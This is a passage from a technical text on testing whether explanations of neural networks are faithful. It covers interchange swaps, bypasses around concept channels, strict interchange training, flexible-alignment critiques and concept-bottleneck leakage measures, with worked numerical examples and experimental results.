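The method works only if designers place each variable in a suitable part of the network. In the digit task, each quarter of the layer had to lie directly above its part of the image, and layers close to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to forecast blood sugar in people with diabetes, notes that different assignments of variables to units can give different results.

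### Swapping the whole message

The simplest high-level model of a channel is a chain from input to message to output. The channel is the cell for the message, and everything else between input and output belongs to the leftover cell. The model has no direct arrow from input to output, so it predicts that replacing the message in a base run with the source run's message will produce the source run's output.

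In the notation used earlier, the message is $e(x)$, everything outside the channel is $r(x)$, and the ordinary output is $y(x) = f(e(x), r(x))$. Suppose the prediction holds for every base $b$ and every source $s$:

$$f(e(s), r(b)) = y(s).$$

Then $f$ does not depend on $r$ in any reachable state, where a reachable state combines a message that some input produces with an $r$ that some input produces. To see this, take any message $e(s)$ and any two bases $b_1$ and $b_2$. By assumption,

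$$f(e(s), r(b_1)) = y(s) = f(e(s), r(b_2)),$$

so with the message fixed, changing $r$ makes no difference. It also follows that two inputs with the same message have the same output. The converse is immediate, because if $f$ ignores $r$ then $f(e(s), r(b)) = f(e(s), r(s)) = y(s)$. Passing every whole-message swap and having no bypass in any reachable state are therefore the same thing.

The proof covers only messages that some input can produce. A user who edits one score by hand may create a message outside this set, and a network could ignore $r$ for every message it normally produces but use $r$ for the edited one.

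A grid makes the condition easier to picture. Give each message a row and each value of $r$ a column, and write the output in each square. Ordinary runs lie on the diagonal, and swaps fill in the rest. There is no bypass if every row is constant. For the patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that needs aspirin to work, with 1 for recovery, the grid is:

| | Drug absent | Drug present |
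|---|---|---|
| No aspirin | 0 | 0 |
| Aspirin | 0 | 1 |

The second row is not constant, so the drug has an effect that does not go through the aspirin.

A researcher can reach any square off the diagonal in two ways: start from $b$ and replace its message with that of $s$, or start from $s$, keep its message, and replace everything else with its values from $b$. Both lead to the state $(e(s), r(b))$, and both tests require the output $y(s)$. Swapping the message and testing the rest of the network are therefore the same experiment when the researcher uses whole messages and all pairs. They differ when the researcher swaps less than the whole message, or replaces only some of what lies outside it.

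The proposition depends on four conditions, and a bypass can go unnoticed if any one of them is missing.

The swap must include the whole message. Suppose the message consists of two numbers and the output is their sum, but the network takes the second number from a copy outside the channel. With (1, 2) as the base and (4, 5) as the source, swapping only the first number gives 4 + 2 = 6, as the hypothesis predicts. Swapping both should give 9, but the network still outputs 6.

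The test must cover all pairs in both orders. Putting the untreated patient's "no aspirin" into the treated patient's run gives 0, which matches the source. Only the opposite swap, which gives 0 where the source has 1, reveals the bypass.

The comparison must use the full output. The photograph could directly affect the classifier, lowering the probability of "gull" from 0.95 to 0.60, without changing the top label. A researcher who compares just the top labels can therefore conclude only that the top label does not depend on $r$.

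Finally, the output after the swap must equal the source's output, not merely change. For example, a network might receive the same number through the channel and through a bypass, and output the average of the two. If the base input is 2 and the source input is 10, swapping in the source's message moves the output from 2 to 6. The message therefore affects the output, but the output doesn't reach 10 because the bypass still carries the 2.

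Practical tests rarely meet all four conditions, and those that do support only a limited claim. A text-only model that starts afresh from its own reasoning passes automatically. So does a network with random weights if a bottleneck is its only path, because its output, though useless, comes from the message alone. The truth-value network also passes if $h_1$ and $h_2$ together count as its message, even though the hypothesis about what each unit stores was wrong.

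To support a claim like "because of the grey wing", the high-level model needs a variable for each concept, and the map $\pi$ becomes the reading, which makes the equation much harder to satisfy. If the reading turns scores of 0.91 and 0.97 into "grey wing present", the high-level model gives the same output for both, so a network that gives different outputs for them fails the test.

### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

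So far, the cells have been sets of units that somebody chose, but trained networks seldom store one variable per unit. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that when researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, instead of setting its weights by hand, they could not align the high-level variables with sets of units. They succeeded after rotating the coordinates of a layer so that each new coordinate mixed several units. A method called distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by adjusting it until swaps in the new coordinates give the outputs that the high-level model predicts.

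Nothing in the definition limits the change of coordinates to a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if it can be any reversible function, and prove that almost any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as pieces of text can.
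- Different inputs leave different values in every layer.
- Every output follows from some setting of each layer.
- The order of the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

In rough outline, the proof supposes that every input produces a distinct activation in a layer. A sufficiently complicated function can then recover the input from the activation and compute the value the algorithm would give to its variable. After a swap, the function can map the result back to an activation that happens to produce the required output. The algorithm's steps are then in the function and need not be in the network.

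The experiments support this and go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task at all. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The high-level model has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible alignment, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. The largest model they tested, from the Pythia family, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an alignment function with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage before and after. On the task with two pairs, random networks reached an IIA of over 80%.

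These results damage any claim that rests on a high IIA and a learned alignment. In practice, though, even the flexible function did not fit every algorithm. For one that stores a copy of the first object, IIA stayed around 50%, apparently because the function was still too small. The alignment for the name task also failed, with low IIA, when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. This suggests that the function had memorised how to steer the network for certain names rather than found a variable that the network uses for names in general.

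One response is to allow only linear alignments. Muratore and Mathis do so for this reason, and Sutter and colleagues recommend it when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, though Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for other cases. Geiger and colleagues had argued in 2023 against building linearity into the definition, because that could exclude structure that is really there.

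Linear alignments can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment can define a new coordinate halfway between the two. When that coordinate is swapped between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, the difference in gender changes the activation along the verb direction, and "is" can become "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, though by construction it does not. They also report finding such features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations.

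### What a channel chosen in advance rules out

A whole-message swap requires no learned alignment, because the designer has specified which part of the system is the channel and the swap replaces all of it. Rewriting the channel in other coordinates would not help a network pass. For any reversible function $\phi$, translating the source's message, putting it into the base run and translating it back gives $\phi^{-1}(\phi(e(s))) = e(s)$, the same message the researcher would have put in without $\phi$. The objection of Sutter and colleagues therefore does not apply to the proposition about bypasses. Their flexible functions work by mixing part of one run with part of another, and a whole-message swap leaves nothing from the base run in the channel to mix in.

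Single-concept swaps keep most of this protection if the labels and the decoding rule were fixed before the test. If unit 17 is "grey wing" and a score above 0.5 means "present", nobody can move the concept to a more convenient direction after seeing which swaps fail. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, alignments that used the original units generally gave the lowest IIA, even though the search could select any units.

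Fixing a unit's meaning in advance also makes it possible to tell when the unit is wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss three conditions for a part of a system to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and it can be wrong. The last condition is hard to apply when the alignment is learned. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal. A high-level model that includes this mistake will fit the network better than the correct model does, and under that model the network has made no mistake. But if a unit has been labelled "grey wing" in advance, a high score on a photograph of a white wing is an error.

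A latent reasoning vector has no labels, so a researcher has to learn how to read it, either by training a decoder or by searching for directions that behave like concepts. This brings back the freedom in choosing a reading, and either method can compute something that the network itself does not. Two checks follow from the evidence above. One is to apply the same procedure to a network with random weights, since a high IIA there shows that the score comes from the procedure. The other is to test the reading on names, objects or combinations that were not used to learn it.

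Interchange training instead holds the alignment fixed and fits the network to it. This is better because the resulting computation is in the network that people will use. But a network can overfit to the swaps it was trained on, just as an alignment can. The digit network trained with swaps only within the same position had an IIA of 99.47% on its training images and 16.88% on the test images, where familiar digits appeared in new places.

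## Intervening on the rest of the network

In interchange training, every swap replaces units that the designer has assigned to a variable. The remaining units always run normally on the base input, so the loss never reflects what would happen if they did not. But an explanation that attributes the output to the message implies both that changing the message changes the output and that changing the rest of the network while keeping the message fixed does not.

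Swapping the whole message over all pairs of inputs would in principle test both claims. But researchers usually swap one variable at a time on a sample of pairs, and a network trained to pass those swaps can still compute anything elsewhere. The direct way to check the second claim is to change the parts of the network outside the channel and require the output to stay the same.

### Contributions that cancel

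Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, describe a high-level model that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three nodes, only one of which is aligned with it. The network can be perfectly accurate, and its aligned node can pass every swap, while the other two nodes still affect the output. The following nodes, with numbers chosen for illustration, behave in this way:

$$A = 3x, \qquad B = x + 2, \qquad C = -x, \qquad \text{output} = A + B + C.$$

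The high-level model stores $3x$ in a variable and then adds 2. Node $A$ is aligned with that variable. The base input is $x = 1$, which gives an output of 5, and the source input is $x = 5$, which gives 17.

| Nodes taken from the source | Network's output | Output if only $A$ matters |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 15 + 3 − 1 = 17 | 17 |
| $B$ | 3 + 7 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| $C$ | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | 5 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 3 + 7 − 5 = 5 | 5 |

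Swapping $A$ gives the right answer for every pair of inputs because $B$ and $C$ always add up to 2, so the IIA is 100% and the interchange loss is zero. Since $A$ is the whole message, there is no bypass in any state where $B$ and $C$ come from the same input. But $B$ and $C$ both respond to $x$, and changing either one alone changes the output. The aligned node also does less than its counterpart in the high-level model, since the 2 comes from $B$.

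If the contributions always cancel, this probably doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know why the output was 17 and not 5. But the cancellation depends on two sets of weights staying matched. If an engineer deletes $B$ to save computation, or further training changes $C$, the input will start to affect the output through a route that the explanation omits. A researcher who had swapped only $A$ would not have known this could happen.

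### The strictness loss

Gupta and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises such nodes. With $U$ as a node that belongs to no high-level variable, and $y_b$ as the correct output for the base input, the strictness loss is

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\!\left( y_b,\; \mathcal{N}_{U \leftarrow s}(b) \right).$$

When an unaligned node is swapped, the target is the base's output, whatever the source. For each pair of inputs, the program first swaps an aligned node and updates the weights, then does the same with an unaligned node, and finally runs the network without a swap and trains it on the ordinary task. This procedure is called strict interchange intervention training. The matching measure, strict IIA, is the share of swaps on unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged. In the three-node network, every swap of $B$ or $C$ alone between different inputs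 changes the output, so strict IIA on those swaps is zero, although ordinary IIA is 100%.

An unaligned node can still contribute to the output after strict training, as long as its contribution is the same for every input. The two goals also compete to some extent. In a test on four tasks, too little weight on the strictness loss lowered strict IIA, and too much lowered ordinary IIA. Freezing the weights outside the circuit and stopping the training signal from reaching them both worked less well, according to Gupta's web page on *InterpBench*, possibly because the networks were small and started from random weights, so the unaligned nodes added noise to the same few dimensions that carried the signal. The strictness loss made some of these nodes much weaker.

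Gupta also disputes the claim by Geiger and colleagues that an interchange loss of zero makes the high-level model a constructive abstraction of the network. They cited a 2019 definition by Beckers and Halpern, but Gupta objects that this definition also covers interventions on leftover nodes. Such an intervention corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model, so it must not change the output, but the interchange loss does not test for this.

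The objection is sound, but strict training does not fully meet the definition either. Suppose a leftover unit is zero on every input and has a large outgoing weight. Setting it to 100 would change the output and so violate the definition. Strict training would miss this violation because it uses only values that real inputs produce, so it would only ever replace zero with zero. It seems reasonable to accept this gap, since the unit has no effect unless somebody sets it by hand.

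### Sixteen networks with known circuits

To compare the two kinds of training, Gupta and colleagues needed high-level models whose workings they knew exactly, so they used Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers. The 16 main programs do things like detecting spam from keywords or removing repeated tokens. For each program, they trained a new transformer to follow the compiled one. The new transformers had up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads had no assigned function. The nodes in the experiment were attention heads and MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately.

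The experimenters trained one set of networks with the strictness loss and another with that loss's weight set to zero. Both sets reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out validation inputs. They then swapped each node in turn and measured how often the output changed.

Unaligned nodes often changed the output in the networks trained without the strictness loss, and did so consistently in the seven randomly chosen tasks that Gupta and colleagues plot in detail. They almost never did in the strictly trained networks. For 15 of the 16 tasks, at least three quarters of the unaligned nodes had an effect of 0.00, and the largest effect of any unaligned node was 0.09. That node was in a network that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, where an output shift of 0.05 counted as a change. Every aligned node had an effect of 1.00 in 11 of the tasks.

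A swap can make a network less confident without changing its answer, so for tasks with a fixed set of answers, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each swap moved the probabilities away from the correct answer. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the probabilities moved as far as the source input's own output. In the strictly trained networks, this measure again clearly separated aligned from unaligned nodes, though less cleanly, because training had rewarded correct answers rather than exact probabilities.

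These networks are tiny and each performs one algorithm, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in large models. It does show that the problem arises in ordinary training, not just in constructed examples. The problem also does not depend on contributions that cancel exactly. The swaps replaced one variable at a time, so a 100% IIA did not provide the guarantee that a whole-message swap would, and some of the unaligned nodes may have been real bypasses.

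Gupta and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, a language model not trained to match a high-level model. Other researchers had published a circuit for completing sentences with the right name. Across 10,000 examples, swapping a single node in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a node outside it. Some nodes outside the circuit had more effect than some inside. These averages leave out the MLP in the first layer, which the published analysis had not studied. Swapping it changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

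### One node at a time, or several together

The three-node network passes if the experimenter swaps $B$ and $C$ together and fails if they swap either one alone. Redundant nodes produce the reverse result. Suppose two unaligned heads each carry the same fact about the input, and a later layer needs only one of them. Swapping one head changes nothing because the other still supplies the fact, so only swapping both reveals that the network uses it. Yang and Wang call this arrangement an OR gate and report that standard circuit-finding methods often detect only part of it.

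Evan Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, raise the speculative concern that strict training could encourage such redundancy. If the program disturbs only one unaligned node per step, the others are always intact, and a later layer could learn to compare them and ignore the one that differs. Ordinary swaps would detect the simplest form of this, in which two spare heads copy the aligned one, because the copies would override the aligned head whenever it was swapped. The risk is greater when the swaps cover only some of the variables.

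Their remedy is to include each unaligned node in the swap with a probability of 50%, so that training covers single nodes, pairs and larger groups. In the three-node network, this would swap exactly one of $B$ and $C$ half of the time, so it would also detect the cancelling pair. Gupta and colleagues used it for the 69 networks they added to the collection after the comparison, and most of these reached a strict IIA above 99.9%. Still, a network with 20 unaligned nodes has more than a million possible groups, so sampling covers a small share of them. Gupta's page lists this growth as one reason the approach is hard to scale.

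### Concept models with a named bypass

The test is simpler for concept models with a deliberate bypass, because the designer knows where the bypass is and can replace all of it at once. Debot and Marra define two ways of running such a model. Let $c$ be the concepts and $z$ the content of the bypass. In default mode, the model computes both from the input:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z).$$

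In bottleneck mode, $z$ no longer depends on the input:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z)\; p(y \mid c, z).$$

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same prediction. With $y_x$ for the prediction in default mode and $\bar{y}_x$ for the one in bottleneck mode,

$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\mathbb{1}[\,y_x = \bar{y}_x\,]\right].$$

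A score of 1 means that removing the bypass changes no prediction. This score differs from the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which measures whether the concepts contain enough information about the label. Debot and Marra imagine a linear predictor that gives every concept a weight of zero and relies on a single bypass unit. If everything in that unit can be inferred from the concepts, completeness is perfect even though the named concepts have no effect on the prediction.

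Anyone who uses the score should correct one figure in the paper. Debot and Marra write that an SIS of 60% measured on 1,000 test inputs has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. The bound that they cite, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability of an error of at least $\epsilon$ on $n$ inputs to $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this to 0.05 with $n = 1000$ gives

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2000}} \approx 0.043,$$

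so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. Getting it down to two points either way would take about 4,600 inputs.

The score also suggests a way to train. Debot and Marra maximise

$$\sum_{(x,c,y)} \Big( \log p(y \mid c, x) + \alpha \log p(c \mid x) - \beta\, \text{DIV}\big(p(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,\bar{p}(y \mid c, x)\big) \Big),$$

where the first two terms reward correct labels and correct concepts, and DIV is a measure of how far apart the two modes' predictions are. A larger $\beta$ makes reliance on the bypass more costly.

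### Faces and sums of digits

One of Debot and Marra's datasets, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labelled facial attributes. The models had to predict whether a face was male, young or attractive from the other attributes, which do not fully determine these labels. The other dataset, MNIST-Addition, shows two handwritten digits and asks for their sum. Its concepts are the digits, which are sufficient to determine the sum. Debot and Marra rounded all concepts to yes or no, so little information can leak through the scores, and a low SIS is mainly evidence about the bypass.

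Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both datasets. This is unsurprising for faces, since the bypass carries information that the attributes lack. The extra training term let users choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher SIS, and the drop in accuracy was sometimes small. For a linear model on CelebA, the most accurate version trained with the term reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed bypass units in the version trained without the term, whereas the large weights belonged to attributes such as grey hair in the version trained with it.

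On the digit task, models with a neural network predictor also relied heavily on the bypass, although they could have learned to add from the concepts. Observing the models without intervening would not reveal this, because every image of a 3 and a 5 leads to the answer 8, whether the model added the two named digits or worked out the sum separately in the bypass. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to keep "3 and 5" as the concepts and replace the bypass. With the extra training term, the same kinds of model reached both high accuracy and a high SIS.

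A linear predictor cannot compute the sum from the digit concepts alone, so linear models were accurate only when they depended entirely on the bypass. A model that predicts with learned logic rules initially had the same problem, though its design should have allowed it to do better. When Debot and Marra gave it rules taken from decision trees, it came close to perfect on both accuracy and independence from the bypass, which shows that the concepts were good enough and the weakness was in how the model learned its rules.

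The size of the bypass effect in the unregularised neural models is uncertain because of how Debot and Marra computed bottleneck mode. Their definition averages the predictions over all the bypass values in the training data. This took too much computation for vector bypasses, so they averaged the vectors and made one prediction from the result. A neural predictor may never have received anything like the average vector, and its prediction could change for that reason alone. The models trained with the extra term instead used a learned vector that they had received throughout training. Some of the difference in SIS between the two groups may therefore come from this difference in training. Replacing each bypass vector with one from another image would show how much.

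### Why correcting concepts is not enough

A more common experiment on these models is to correct wrong concepts. This doesn't change the bypass, so accuracy can rise a lot even in a model that depends on both the concepts and the bypass.

A bottleneck can look ideal when a user corrects its concepts, even if a bypass supplies information that every prediction depends on. For example, a model might classify 100 photographs of herring gulls and common gulls using concepts that can tell a gull from a crow but do not include leg colour, which separates the two gulls. The bypass supplies the leg colour. In 15 photographs, the model gets the wing colour wrong and outputs "crow". When a user corrects the wing colour, accuracy rises from 85% to 100%, but the bypass still determines which gull the model outputs in every photograph.

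Debot and Marra add that the size of the gain also depends on factors such as the model's architecture and whether the corrected concepts resemble those in its training data. But their training term, which discourages use of the bypass, also made the models respond more to corrections, since a model without another source of information has to use the concepts. Methods that directly encourage models to use concepts, including one that switches the bypass off for random batches during training, raised the SIS by less.

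Correcting concepts can still be a useful check for leakage when the model has no bypass. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a model's accuracy using its own concept predictions with its accuracy using the true concepts. The reasoning is that a model that relied on anything beyond the concept values should do worse when it receives only those values. In a model with a bypass, the extra information would still get through after the correction, so accuracy might not fall.

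### The replacement value

Testing the rest of the network requires replacing its real values with others, and the result can depend on the replacements chosen. Setting $B$ and $C$ to zero in the three-node network changes the output from 5 to 3, although together they carry no information about $x$. Replacing values with zero therefore makes a constant contribution look like a bypass. Zero may also be a value the network never produces. The strictly trained networks of Gupta and colleagues look less clean under this replacement than under the swaps they were trained on.

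Using the mean avoids the first problem. If $x$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, the mean of $B$ is 5 and the mean of $C$ is −3. Replacing both with their means correctly leaves the output at 5. Replacing only $B$ gives 7, which shows that $B$ matters. But when $x = 3$, $B$ already equals its mean, so replacing it changes nothing. The mean can also be as artificial as zero, since a unit that is always 0 or 1 may have a mean of 0.5.

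Resampling avoids artificial values by taking the value from another real input, as a swap does. It has to cover many source inputs, because a single one may happen to match the base input. Resampling can create unnatural combinations, such as one bird's concepts with another bird's bypass, but these are often the ones that distinguish the two explanations.

The patients with the drug and the aspirin show how far the choice can move a score. One patient takes neither and does not recover. The other takes both and recovers. Keep each patient's aspirin as it was, replace the drug, and count how many outcomes stay the same:

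| Replacement for the drug | Outcomes unchanged |
|---|---|
| Zero (no drug) | 50% |
| The value from a randomly chosen patient | 75% |
| The single value that gives the most agreement (full dose) | 100% |

The mean would be half a dose, and neither patient's result says what that does.

The 100% score is correct. If every prediction stays the same under one fixed replacement, the message alone is enough to work out the prediction on those inputs. But this doesn't show that the network ignores the bypass, because the drug still determines what happens to a patient who has taken aspirin. A learned replacement, like the one Debot and Marra use in training, tends towards the most favourable value and could hide such a dependence. A low score under a fixed replacement is also ambiguous, since another value might have left the predictions unchanged. Resampling over all pairs gives 100% here only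 if the drug makes no difference at either level of aspirin.

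## Information the channel carries beyond its reading

A channel without a bypass can still leak, because the system may use more of the message than its reading includes. This can make an explanation false even when the message is a single concept score.

Suppose a bird classifier has no bypass, and its screen shows "wing is grey" whenever the grey-wing score $g$ is above 0.5. All the gulls and terns in its photographs have grey wings, but the attribute predictor gives gulls a score of 0.86 and terns 0.83. The species predictor computes

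$$P(\text{gull}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-200(g - 0.845)}},$$

which is 0.95 for the gulls and 0.05 for the terns. The classifier gets every bird right, and the screen shows the same words for both species.

A user who doubts the explanation "gull because the wing is grey" might set a gull's score to 0.05, which means "wing is not grey". The gull probability drops to almost zero, as the explanation predicts. But suppose the user then opens a photograph of a tern, agrees that its wing is grey, and sets the score to 1 to confirm it. The output changes from "tern" to "gull", although the reading is still "wing is grey". The classifier was separating the species by a difference of 0.03 in the score, which the explanation leaves out.

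Training can easily produce such a code. If a network learns attributes and species together, the usual penalty for the attribute is $-\ln g$, which is 0.15 at a score of 0.86 and 0.19 at 0.83. Lowering the terns' scores adds less than 0.04 per photograph to this penalty, but it cuts the species penalty from 0.69 to 0.05 if nothing else separates the two species.

### Models that were too accurate

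Researchers first noticed leakage in models that predicted better than their concepts should have allowed. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from one concept at a time and compared each with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the concept's true value. Across ten concepts, the oracle's root-mean-square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Models that learned the concept and the grade jointly had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Because the single-concept joint models predicted the grade better than the true concept did, their concept scores must have contained information besides the concept.

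Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested that training the two parts independently might be the only way to get the promised benefits of concept models. Sequential training does not reward the attribute predictor for encoding the label, but there may have been leakage there too, since their sequential models matched the oracle or beat it by up to 0.09 on all ten concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when training does not reward it. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both concepts were false for every image. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. If the scores had carried only the true-or-false labels, it would have done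 no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

This happens because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for that concept, so images at different distances get different scores even if the concept is absent from all of them. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' position along the direction in which they varied most, and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

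Some differences between scores express confidence, but this experiment also shows that a difference like the one between 0.83 and 0.86 for the wing need not. The collection contained no 4s, so a well-calibrated detector would have given "is a 4" a score of zero for every image. The differences that the second network used were therefore not evidence about the concept.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "at least two of these three numbers are positive", and the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When exactly one of the first two numbers is positive, the label depends on the third, so the two concepts alone cannot be used to rank these cases against each other. Such pairs make up a quarter of the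 comparisons, and guessing gets half of them right, so the best possible AUC from the two concepts is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn that concept.

### Penalising the surplus

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces these results to the lack of any penalty on what a unit encodes besides its concept. In statistical terms, the unit is *sufficient* for the concept but not *minimal*. With $Z_j$ as the unit's value, $C_j$ as the true concept and $X$ as the input, minimality requires

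$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0,$$

so that anyone who knows the concept learns nothing more about the image from the unit.

To approximate this, the paper adds a penalty on the squared distance between the unit's value and a target that depends only on the concept's label, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". It also adds random noise to the unit's value. In the example with grey wings, the penalty would pull gulls and terns towards the same value, and the noise would make any small remaining difference hard to use.

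The experiments measure how much the units reduce uncertainty about selected features of the image that are not among the concepts, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with models trained under the strictest penalty. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Surplus, ordinary | Surplus, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
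|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the first two datasets, the task is to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about it. Most of the ordinary models' accuracy on these datasets came from leakage, since models that predict from rounded concepts reached only 24% and 30%. The penalty hardly reduced the surplus on CIFAR-10, so the method has not solved the problem for varied photographs. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on the three photographic datasets.

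A small measured surplus can still matter a lot. With the weakest penalty, the surplus on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, yet accuracy was still 100%. The measure covered only floor and wall colour, but the model had to predict shape, so its units must also have carried information about shape.

### Two leakage scores and a misleading zero

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two scores that are now in wider use. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. With $\hat{C}_i$ as the prediction, $C_i$ as the true value and $Y$ as the label, it is present when

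$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In the gull and tern example, the true value is "grey" for every bird, so it carries no information about the species. If the species are equally common, the score carries one bit of information about the species. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the information that predicted concepts carry about each other beyond what the true values carry about each other.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, computed both scores on a benchmark of drawings of fictional robots. A model has to decide whether each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent" from body parts such as head shape and antennae. Because they wrote the rule that links body parts to labels, they know every true concept. The models in this comparison had an incomplete list, with concepts for only six of the ten foot types in the test set:

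| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic (a distribution for each concept) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based (joint scoring of concepts and label) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model scores near zero because its concept predictions do not need to carry extra information. Until someone corrects a concept, the model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its low score is therefore not evidence that its explanations are faithful, since they describe concepts that did not produce the output. The scores come from a single training run, so the order of the other models is uncertain, but the reason for the near-zero score does not depend on the run.

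CTL and ICL can also miss leakage that is spread over several concepts. Suppose gulls and terns are equally common and all have grey wings and hooked beaks. Half of the gulls get scores of (0.83, 0.83) for the two concepts and half get (0.86, 0.86), while half of the terns get (0.83, 0.86) and half get (0.86, 0.83). Each score is equally likely to be high or low for either species, so neither score alone carries information about the species. The two scores are also independent across all the birds. CTL and ICL are therefore both zero, but a species predictor can identify every bird's species by checking whether its two scores match.

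A high value is not conclusive either, because it shows that the message carries surplus information but not that the system uses it. Finding out whether the system uses it requires an intervention, as it did for the arithmetic network in which a probe found a sum that the network didn't use.

### Replacing a message with one that reads the same

Let $\rho(m)$ be the reading of message $m$. A same-reading replacement takes a source input $s$ whose message has the same reading as that of the base input $b$, and requires the output to stay put:

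$$\rho(e(s)) = \rho(e(b)) \;\Rightarrow\; f(e(s), r(b)) = f(e(b), r(b)).$$

A tern's message fails this test in a gull's run, because 0.83 and 0.86 both read "wing is grey" and the output changes.

A classifier that always outputs "gull" would pass a test that only swaps messages with the same reading, so the experimenter must also insert messages with different readings and check that the output changes as the high-level model predicts. The reading must be coarse enough for the swap test to be useful. If it records every decimal place, only identical messages have the same reading, and any system passes.

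When there is no bypass and the experimenter replaces whole messages, the test needs no intervention. The output after the replacement is the source's ordinary output, so the test fails if two photographs have the same reading but different outputs. Photographs of different species will rarely match on all 112 attributes, so the experimenter has to replace one score at a time. Single replacements also detect the code spread over two scores, since changing (0.83, 0.83) to (0.86, 0.83) changes the output from gull to tern.

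Skirzyński and colleagues ran a version of this test. They rounded each concept the model predicted to yes or no, then inserted the value the model uses for that answer, as if a user had supplied it. This leaves the yes-or-no reading of every concept unchanged. On the incomplete list of robot concepts, the standard model's accuracy changed by 0.0 points, although its CTL was above zero. Its label predictor had learned from true yes-or-no values, which may be why it did not use the extra information. The energy-based model lost 6.0 points despite its near-zero CTL, because any correction switches it from predicting from the image to predicting from the concepts. For these two models, the leakage scores did not match the effect of the intervention.

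The test was most revealing for label-free models, whose concept scores come from a vision-language model. They lost 5 to 11 points, depending on how the concepts were chosen, when Skirzyński and colleagues inserted the models' own answers. They lost about as much with the true answers, and the two losses were the same to one decimal place for two of the three sets of concepts. The models did worse because they lost the exact scores, and it made little difference whether the new answers were correct. These figures cover only the robots whose concepts the experimenters changed.

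The effect was larger on bird photographs. With 25 species, a label-free model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the experimenters corrected every concept. The same correction raised the accuracy of a model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. These results come from single runs, but a user who chose between the two models by initial accuracy alone would have picked the one whose predictions were much less related to the named concepts.

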